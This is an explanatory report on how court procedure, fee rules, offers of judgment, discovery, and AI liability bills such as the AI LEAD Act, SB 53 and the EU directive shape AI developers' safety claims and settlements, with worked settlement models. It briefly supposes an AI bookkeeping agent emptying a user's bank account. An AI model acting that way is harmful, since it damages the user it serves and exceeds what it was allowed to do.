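# How court rules on fees, settlement offers and discovery would shape AI developers' safety claims and settlements

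## How does a lawsuit over AI harm reach a settlement?

Someone who blames an AI system for harm they suffered can sue the company that built it. Substantive law, such as negligence law, determines what the plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove. Procedural law governs how the case runs, including how much detail she must supply at the start, which of the company's internal documents she can see, who pays the lawyers, and what it costs a party to turn down a reasonable offer. Procedure matters a great deal in practice because few cases reach a verdict. In the US federal courts, about one civil case in a hundred goes to trial. Judges dismiss many of the others, and many more end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops her claim.

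Court procedure affects what an AI developer tells people about risk and how it chooses to end a lawsuit. A safety claim is any statement by a developer about the risks or safeguards of its system, whether in marketing, a safety report, a legally required document or an investor filing. A plaintiff can use a safety claim as evidence and may be able to compare it with the developer's private records. Once sued, the developer can settle openly, settle in secret or fight.

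### From complaint to trial

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what happened and which laws the defendant allegedly broke. On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia filed one in a federal court in Florida against Character Technologies, whose app lets users converse with chatbot characters. She also sued the company's two co-founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, traced her case through the court's docket. The case went through most of the stages that an AI lawsuit can reach.

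Plaintiffs in such cases mostly rely on old legal grounds, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. The usual ones are:

- negligence: the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that failure caused the harm;
- defective design: the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, which under "strict liability" a plaintiff can prove without showing carelessness;
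- failure to warn: the developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users;
- misrepresentation: the developer made a false statement, and the plaintiff relied on it to her cost;
- consumer protection: the developer broke a state statute against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Most complaints combine several legal grounds. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicide of their teenage son Adam. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they claim strict liability and negligence (each for both defective design and failure to warn), wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Three suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October also allege invasion of privacy, manslaughter and aiding suicide.

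The developer usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes for the moment that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and decides whether the law would then give her a remedy. OpenAI filed such a motion in September 2026 in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

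In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the motions on 20 May 2025, seven months after the complaint. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and released Alphabet from the suit, but let everything else proceed. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also accepted that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas expressed within it. Garcia could now seek evidence for her remaining claims, none of which had yet been proved.

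During discovery, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. In the federal courts, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, except confidential exchanges with lawyers, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. AI cases involve a large volume of material. In the petition behind San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for several plaintiffs predicted discovery of "terabytes of electronically stored data". The developer holds most of this material and pays to search and review it.

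Some allegations depend on evidence obtained in discovery. Families who sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's advice to refer the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Internal emails and sworn testimony might resolve the dispute, but chat logs from a user's phone cannot.

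A developer that hands over such material normally asks for a protective order, a court order that limits who may see it. The parties often agree on a broad order at the outset, and each then marks its own documents as confidential. The plaintiff's lawyers can read and use the documents, but reporters, regulators and plaintiffs in other cases usually cannot. The public has a stronger right to see a document once it becomes evidence at trial.

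After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no important fact is in dispute. If the judge refuses, the case goes to trial, and the loser can appeal.

The parties can settle at any point. Garcia and the defendants told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had reached a settlement in principle through a mediator, and on 15 October she dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she cannot bring it again. The terms are not on the docket. In a confidential settlement, the parties agree to keep the terms, and often the underlying evidence, secret. The agreement may also require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the documents they obtained in discovery.

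### Who pays the lawyers

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. US federal courts and almost all state courts follow this rule unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. Alaska is the well-known exception. Under its Civil Rule 82, the loser normally pays part of the winner's lawyers' fees.

Few families could pay a law firm by the hour to fight a company of OpenAI's size, so injured people usually hire lawyers for a contingency fee. The lawyer takes a share of whatever the client recovers, often a third, and gets nothing if the client loses. The firm normally advances the expenses too, so it chooses cases carefully. If a firm expects to spend $1m on a trial and sees a 60% chance of winning, a one-third fee covers that outlay, on average, only if the award would be more than $5m. Claims over a death or a lasting injury can be worth that much. A user who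 lost $3,000 through a chatbot's bad tax advice has too small a claim, so it will reach court only as part of a class action, in which one suit covers many people, or through a public official.

England and most of Europe use a loser-pays rule, also called the English rule, under which the losing side pays the winner's reasonable legal costs. A plaintiff with a strong case gains from this rule, while one with a doubtful case risks a bill larger than her savings.

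The one-way fee award falls between the two, letting a winning plaintiff but not a winning defendant recover legal fees from the other side. US legislatures have written it into civil rights statutes and some consumer protection laws, mainly to make small claims worth a lawyer's time.

An offer of judgment is a formal settlement offer that makes a party who refuses it pay some of the other side's later costs if that party does no better at trial. If a developer offers $4m, the plaintiff refuses and the jury awards her $3m, she owes the developer part of what it spent after the offer. Whether that part includes lawyers' fees varies widely by jurisdiction.

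### Why states and investors sue under other rules

A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, sues on behalf of the public with legal powers that private plaintiffs lack. Attorneys general can usually demand documents from a company before they file a lawsuit. Under many consumer protection statutes, they need not show that any particular person believed a false statement or was harmed by it. They ask for civil penalties and for orders that change the company's conduct. The state, or an outside firm working for a share of the recovery, pays for the case, so attorneys general can sue over small losses spread across many residents. Their settlements are normally public, often as court orders.

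Investors who sue claim that a false statement inflated the price of the shares or other securities they bought. Congress tightened the rules for these suits in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because it was concerned that lawyers were filing weak cases whenever a share price fell and using the expense of discovery to extract a settlement. Investors must now identify each misleading statement and plead facts that strongly suggest the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was false. Discovery generally stops until the judge rules on any motion to dismiss. In a class action, the judge must also approve any settlement after investors are notified, which makes the amount public.

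A single false safety claim could therefore lead to three suits in which the plaintiffs see the developer's files at different stages. The state might see them before it sued. An injured user would normally see them after defeating a motion to dismiss, and the developer's shareholders only after defeating one under a stricter standard.

### The suits now pending

There is no public register of suits over AI harm, and totals depend on which suits are included. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits on 7 November 2025, eight against OpenAI and five against Character Technologies and Google. Plaintiffs had filed seven of the 13 the day before.

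The largest group of suits is in California, where a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding brings similar suits from different counties before one judge. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court approved coordination of 12 suits against OpenAI, five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, a plaintiff in a separate suit, opposed it. Murphy barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over, but still required the two sides to negotiate in good faith over discovery already under way. The Judicial Council then placed the proceeding in San Francisco, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reported. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the small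 local outlet The San Francisco Focal, gives the most recent count available, 33 suits by 1 December 2026. The plaintiffs include Charbel Habib, of Rabieh in Lebanon, whose son died at 15, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Federal courts are also hearing some of these cases. Tumbler Ridge families filed seven suits in San Francisco in April, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and others followed by September. A proposed class action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, is going ahead in California. A judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported in September.

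States sued OpenAI later, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October, each in its own courts and chiefly over what the company had said about safety. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days, eight from those states and five from private plaintiffs. British Columbia had sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 12 November, advocacy groups asked a court to stop five AI companies from developing their systems further (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

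OpenAI alone faces at least 40 private suits, if all the Tumbler Ridge cases are still open, and at least nine by US states.

### The settlement range

Whether a suit settles depends on what each side expects from a trial. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed the standard economic model of this decision in the early 1970s. Suppose both sides agree that a jury would award $10m if the plaintiff won. A trial would cost her $1m and the developer $2m. She puts her chance of winning at 60%, and the developer puts it at 35%.

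Under the American rule she pays her own costs whether she wins or loses. The least she would accept is what she expects to keep after a trial:

(her chance of winning × award) − her trial cost = (0.60 × $10m) − $1m = $5m

The developer also pays its own costs either way. The most it would pay to avoid a trial is what it expects the trial to cost:

(its estimate of her chance × award) + its trial cost = (0.35 × $10m) + $2m = $5.5m

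The settlement range lies between these two figures, $5m and $5.5m. Each side expects to do better by settling at a price in this range than by going to trial, so the case settles. The model does not determine the price within the range, which depends on bargaining. An even split would give $5.25m.

A settlement range exists when the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the award, is less than their combined trial costs. In the example the gap is 25 percentage points, worth $2.5m, against combined costs of $3m. If the award were $12m, her minimum and the developer's maximum would both be $6.2m. At $15m they would go to trial, because she would want at least $8m and the developer would pay no more than $7.25m. The strength of the claim does not by itself affect whether a range exists. If both sides gave her a 10% chance of winning $10m, they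 could still settle for anything up to $3m.

Only future costs affect what each side will accept in a settlement. Suppose the parties bargain again after each has spent half its budget, and their estimates haven't changed. The plaintiff's minimum has risen to $5.5m and the developer's maximum has dropped to $4.5m, so no amount is acceptable to both. A case that did not settle early will settle late only if the parties' estimates have moved closer together.

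Coordination like that under way in San Francisco also changes these figures, because plaintiffs who share the work of discovery each pay less for it. If the plaintiff's cost fell from $1m to $400,000, her minimum would be $5.6m, just above what the developer would pay, so they would not settle. But judges in mass litigation often try a few cases first, and those verdicts tend to bring everyone's estimates closer together.

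The model also assumes that each case stands alone and that only money matters. A developer facing dozens of similar suits may fear that losing one will make all the others more expensive. If it put that damage at $3m, the most it would pay to settle would rise to $6.55m. A parent who wants the facts made public may turn down any settlement that requires silence, even one of $5.5m.

### The selection effect

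Comparing settlements before and after a procedural rule is adopted can be a badly misleading way to measure the rule's effect. The rule may change which cases people file, settle or try, so the cases before and after are not alike. This distortion is called the selection effect.

A loser-pays rule can raise the average settlement by deterring weak claims, even if no plaintiff receives more. Suppose ten plaintiffs sue AI developers each year. Five have strong claims and settle for $5m each, and five have weak claims and settle for $1m each, so the average is $3m. If a loser-pays rule then deters four of the plaintiffs with weak claims, the average of the remaining six settlements is about $4.3m. The developers' total bill falls from $30m to $26m, but a researcher who looked only at the average would report that the rule had raised settlements by 44%.

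Trials give a skewed picture for a related reason. With the costs and award in the example above, a case goes to trial only if the two sides' estimates differ by more than 30 points, so juries mainly see the disputes on which the parties disagree most. When both sides think the plaintiff's case is overwhelming, they settle. Moen noted in late October 2026 that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. That does not show that the claims lack merit, because Garcia's survived a motion to dismiss and then settled, and most of the suits against OpenAI are too recent to have reached a jury.

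Researchers can get around the problem by comparing states that changed a rule with states that did not, over the same years, and by following every claim from the start, including those that are later dropped. Liability insurers keep records of that kind for medical and car-accident claims, which is a large part of why most of the measured evidence on procedural rules comes from those fields. No public records of this kind cover claims against AI developers.

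## Which procedural rules are in current AI laws and bills?

Courts apply their general rules of procedure to suits against AI developers unless a statute changes them, and few AI statutes do. Lawmakers who have addressed procedure have mostly decided who may sue and whether a winning plaintiff recovers lawyers' fees. The European Union has gone further and changed how courts treat a developer that withholds evidence.

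Five laws and bills matter most. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal claim for harm caused by AI. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety documents. Each EU member state has to turn the revised Product Liability Directive into national law.

| Law or bill | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who may sue | Lawyers' fees | Evidence and burden of proof |
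|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US, S.2937) | Introduced September 2025, not passed | Injured people, classes, state attorneys general, US Attorney General | One-way, for the suing side | Court may infer a defect from the kind of incident |
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation | One-way, for the plaintiff | No special rule |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general; employees, over retaliation | One-way, for employees | Burden shifts to the developer in retaliation cases |
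| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | No rule for private parties | No special rule |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Injured people | Left to national law | Court can order disclosure and presume a defect after a refusal |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. A plaintiff would have to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that one of four things caused her harm: careless design, careless warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been. The bill defines an express warranty as any material, positive statement, promise or description relating to the product.

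That definition covers many safety claims. Suppose a developer advertised that its chatbot always gives a crisis line number when a user mentions suicide, and in one conversation it gave none. A parent could sue because the chatbot didn't do what the developer advertised, without proving that the developer was careless. The bill does not require the user to have relied on the statement or even read it, but the parent would still have to show that the failure caused the harm. A statement that the company cares about safety would be much harder to sue over.

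Individuals, their legal representatives, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. The list does not include companies, although the heading of the main liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, that period would not start until they turned 18. The act would also apply to harm that occurred before it passed, if the suit was filed afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), warned that applying the act retroactively raises due process and fairness concerns.

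Section 301 of the AI LEAD Act allows whoever brings a suit to obtain "reasonable attorney fees" for a violation. It does not provide fees for a winning developer, so the fee award is one-way. The Act does not use the phrase "prevailing party", which is common in US fee statutes and which courts have interpreted for decades. It also leaves open whether a judge must award fees or merely may. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, leaves out the fee provision.

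The bill's rules on proof help plaintiffs in one respect and burden them in another. In a design case, a court could infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. American courts already allow a similar inference in ordinary product cases. The inference would help a user whose AI bookkeeping agent emptied her bank account overnight, because properly working software does not do that. It would be much less help to the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, because suicide does not ordinarily result from a defective product.

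Without the inference, a plaintiff who alleges careless design has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". The best proof is often in the developer's own files, such as records of a safeguard that its engineers tested and then dropped. The bill has no discovery rule, so the plaintiff would have to get these records through ordinary discovery.

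Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would bar developers from enforcing terms, in contracts with business customers or in user conditions, that waive a right, "proscribe[] any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit liability. This is clearly aimed at clauses that send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions. Arbitration usually gives the plaintiff less discovery and keeps the case file out of public view. But the section does not use the word "arbitration". In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the US Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause despite a consumer statute that voided waivers of consumers' rights, because Congress had not been clear enough about arbitration. The AI LEAD Act's wording is stronger because it refers to forums, but developers would surely challenge it in court.

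Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as only introduced as of 3 August. Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will very probably have to reintroduce it. The text may survive in Title VII of a 2026 discussion draft from Senator Blackburn's office, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which has the same section headings. Like the bill, the draft would void contract terms that waive rights, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

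Two newer proposals concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

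### Chatbot laws that let users sue

California's SB 243 already provides a one-way fee award for some AI cases. It covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs, but not customer service bots. Operators must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm and publish its details on their websites. They must also make clear that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break.

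Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, damages and reasonable lawyers' fees. The damages are the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A winning operator can't recover lawyers' fees under the statute, though California's ordinary rules may let it recover minor court costs such as filing fees.

The fee award matters most when the loss is small. Suppose an operator failed four times to remind a 15-year-old to take a break, and the family can show an injury but no large financial loss. If the court counted each failure as a violation, the damages would be $4,000, and a lawyer working for a third of that would receive about $1,300. If the court also ordered the operator to pay for 150 hours of work at $400 an hour, the lawyer would receive $60,000, which would be a reason to take the case.

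Another California statute, AB 316, took effect on the same day. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of her case.

Other states considered chatbot bills with private suits at the start of 2026. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) reviewed several in January, when they were pending:

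- Michigan SB 760 would let minors and their guardians sue, and claim punitive damages, over chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm or of erotic conversation with a child. A private plaintiff would need actual harm, but the attorney general could seek penalties without it.
- Florida SB 482 would allow minors and guardians to sue for up to $10,000 per violation, within one year. Only the state could seek punitive damages.
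- Minnesota SF 1886 would require businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to an AI system. Individuals could recover their actual losses, and statutory damages of up to $1,000 per violation.

These sums are too low to matter much to a large developer in any one case, but they add up in a class action. At $1,000 per violation, 50,000 users with one violation each would together have a $50m claim. A company facing a claim that large might settle even if it thought the claim was weak.

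Bills in Congress would also allow private suits. Steptoe's examples are Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, Representative Valerie Foushee's People-First Chatbot Act and Representative Kevin Mullin's CHATBOT Act, none of which had moved past introduction in August. The package that has moved furthest, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, passed the House on 29 June 2026 and includes chatbot disclosure rules for minors. Steptoe's entries for the package and its chatbot provisions don't mention private suits.

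### Published safety frameworks and false statements

SB 53 regulates what developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power, tell the public about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit that risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model.

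The statute bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they are following their own framework. The ban does not cover a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

In SB 53, "catastrophic" refers only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers would therefore not break SB 53, although it might well break California's general consumer protection law.

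Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which run up to $1m per violation. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework also faces a penalty, so a precise public commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one. A private person has no claim under SB 53 for a false statement, but might try California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who lost money or property sue over business practices that break another law. The Raine family has already invoked it against OpenAI. Such a suit could bring a court order or the return of money, but not damages. Nobody yet knows whether courts would accept a breach of SB 53 as the underlying violation.

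Private plaintiffs can still use what the law makes public. They can quote a published framework in a complaint, months before any discovery, to show which risks the developer had identified and what it had promised to do about them. This helps the complaint survive a motion to dismiss.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It exempts those reports from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. But the exemption applies to state agencies and gives the developer no privilege in court, so a plaintiff can ask for the developer's own copy in discovery. Developers may also redact trade secrets or security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years, and a plaintiff can ask for those too.

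SB 53's most developed procedural rules cover employees. Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks can sue if the developer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and the court may award lawyers' fees to those who win. If an employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The law provides neither fee awards nor a lighter burden of proof to people harmed by a false safety statement.

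New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the act. Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor's finding that a developer had departed from its framework would help a plaintiff because it would not come from her own paid expert.

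### Court-ordered disclosure in the European Union

Courts in most of continental Europe do not have American-style discovery. A plaintiff generally has to prove her case with documents she already holds or can identify precisely, which is very hard against a software company. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) changes that for people harmed by defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

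Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court has to take trade secrets into account and can protect them when it orders disclosure. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so a developer might not be able to comply by handing over millions of raw log files. The manufacturer can also ask for disclosure from the claimant.

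If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. For example, if a court orders a developer to produce its tests of how a chatbot responds to users in crisis and the developer refuses, the claimant no longer has to prove the defect. She still has to prove her damage and, in principle, that the defect caused it. Refusing therefore makes sense for the developer only if the documents would hurt its case more than the presumption would, or if it has a strong argument on causation.

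Courts must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a claimant has established a defect, courts must presume that it caused any damage typical of such defects. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, courts must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, but they go further than the inference in the AI LEAD Act, which a court could decline to draw.

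The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a tax penalty after bad advice from a chatbot. Only individuals can claim, and a manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid liability. National law still decides who pays legal costs, and it is usually the loser.

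Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. In December 2025, Germany's government approved a bill to replace its product liability act. If a national parliament is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed, but they would find it difficult to create a new power to order disclosure that way. The 1985 directive continues to apply to AI systems already on sale, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

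A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have added disclosure orders and a presumption of causation to ordinary negligence claims over AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that no agreement was foreseeable.

### Protection from suit in return for disclosure

Some lawmakers would instead offer developers protection from suits if they publish information about their systems. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the "carrot". It argues that, in principle, developers can be fully open about their practices if they don't have to fear being sued.

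The main federal example is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 and which had not advanced by August 2026. It covers mistakes that an AI product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil suits if it published a model card (a summary of the model's testing and limits) and the specification for how the model should behave. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and promptly update all these documents when it found new ones. The bill gives no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct, as NBC News reported, and it excludes self-driving vehicles. It would not affect the pending suits over teenagers' deaths, because the teenagers used the chatbots directly rather than through a professional.

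Illinois SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if the developer had published its safety protocol and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois enacted a different frontier law, SB 315, that summer.

Several states have proposed safe harbours for companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Texas has enacted a defence of this type, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the act that contains it, so the defence does not protect companies from private suits.

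Even uncertain immunity would sharply reduce settlements. In the earlier example, the settlement range ran from $5m to $5.5m. Suppose both sides think there is an 80% chance that the judge will dismiss the case because the developer met the conditions for immunity, and that arguing the point costs the plaintiff $100,000 and the developer $200,000. The least she would accept falls to (0.20 × $5m) − $0.1m = $0.9m, and the most the developer would pay falls to (0.20 × $5.5m) + $0.2m = $1.3m. If they split the difference, they would settle for $1.1m, about a fifth of the earlier amount.

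Neither bill specifies whether a judge should rule on immunity before or after discovery. The order matters because a developer could publish a model card that omits its worst test results, and plaintiffs with access to its files are best placed to find out. If the judge rules before discovery, an incomplete document protects the developer as well as an honest one does. If the judge first allows discovery into what the developer knew and when, the developer loses much of the protection the immunity was supposed to give it. Allowing discovery first still seems better, because the immunity would otherwise reward publication whether or not the document was accurate.

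### Federal bills that would override state law

Most pending claims against AI developers arise under state law, so Congress could affect them more by displacing state law than by adding any federal claim. How much state law a federal act displaces depends on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred patients' negligence and strict liability suits, because a jury verdict imposes a requirement too. A clause that seems to concern only state regulation can therefore end private suits, unless another clause preserves them.

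The bills differ a lot in how far they would displace state law. The AI LEAD Act would displace it only where the two conflict, and would let states give stronger protection. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Representative Jay Obernolte, would prevent states from imposing new substantive transparency obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. According to Steptoe's summary, it targets laws like SB 53 and leaves ordinary injury claims alone. Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, reported that on 1 September Trahan was still urging a House committee to take up the bill.

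The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office, describes the draft as making the leading states' transparency and audit rules a national standard, with civil penalties for developers that don't comply.

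Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two Senate aides described an obligation on companies to design safe products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). If injured users could not sue to enforce the duty and the override reached injury claims, they would be worse off than they are today.

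Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules, but a broad clause would preserve others. That clause could still allow wide use of general state consumer protection law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The White House published its own framework for Congress in March 2026. According to The Fulcrum's summary, it recommends that Congress set one national standard, not hold developers responsible for a third party's misuse of their tools, and avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. States could still enforce their own laws protecting children and consumers. A rule on third-party misuse would help OpenAI most in the suits over the shootings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge, where the user harmed other people, and less in suits over a user's own suicide.

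Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so their argument holds only if Congress leaves the states' injury claims in place.

### Offers of judgment

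Neither the enacted laws described here nor the AI LEAD Act contains an offer-of-judgment rule. If a developer makes a formal settlement offer in a suit under one of them, the court's general rule on such offers applies.

The wording of an AI statute can still affect how much a plaintiff loses by refusing a settlement offer. In *Marek v. Chesny* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who refuses a formal offer in federal court and then wins no more than the offer cannot recover her later lawyers' fees if the statute she sued under treats those fees as part of "costs". The AI LEAD Act allows "reasonable attorney fees and other litigation costs". The word "other" suggests that fees are one kind of cost, and a developer would certainly argue that. If courts agreed, a plaintiff who turned down $4m and won $3m would have to pay her lawyers herself for all their work after the offer, including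 the trial. The bill's one-way fee award would then be worth least to plaintiffs who refuse an early offer in order to see the developer's files.

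## What happens when the loser pays the winner's lawyers?

A loser-pays rule raises the stakes of a trial because the loser also pays the winner's lawyers. In the running example of a $10m claim, a trial costs the plaintiff $1m and the developer $2m. The plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 60%, while the developer puts it at 35%. Under the American rule, both sides would accept a settlement between $5m and $5.5m.

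Suppose instead that the loser pays the full $3m that the two sides spend. The plaintiff would owe nothing for lawyers if she won and $3m if she lost, so the least she would accept is:

(0.60 × $10m) − (0.40 × $3m) = $4.8m

The developer would owe nothing if it won and $13m if it lost, so the most it would pay is:

0.35 × $13m = $4.55m

The least she will accept is $250,000 more than the most the developer will pay, so the case goes to trial. The developer's maximum has fallen much further than her minimum, because the developer expects to win and get its $2m back. The two sides can now settle only if their estimates of her chance of winning differ by no more than 23 percentage points, compared with 30 under the American rule. Katz (1998) explains in *Indemnity of Legal Fees* that the more confident each side is of winning, the less of its own costs it expects to bear. People who are still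 fighting a lawsuit tend to be optimistic, so this effect usually outweighs their fear of paying the other side's costs.

Models in which one side has private information lead to the same conclusion, and they fit AI cases well because the developer knows what is in its files. Suppose the plaintiff thinks there is a 45% chance that the developer's internal tests are damaging. She would win 60% of the time against a developer with damaging tests and 30% of the time against one with clean tests. Under the American rule, the developer would pay up to $8m to settle if its tests were damaging and up to $5m if they were clean. Demanding $8m would bring her $4.7m on average, because a developer with clean tests would refuse and go to trial. She therefore demands $5m, which either type of developer would accept, and the case settles. Under loser-pays, the most the developer would pay is $7.8m if its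 tests were damaging and $3.9m if they were clean. Demanding $7.8m would now bring her about $4m on average, slightly more than the $3.9m she could be sure of getting, so she demands $7.8m and a developer with clean tests goes to trial.

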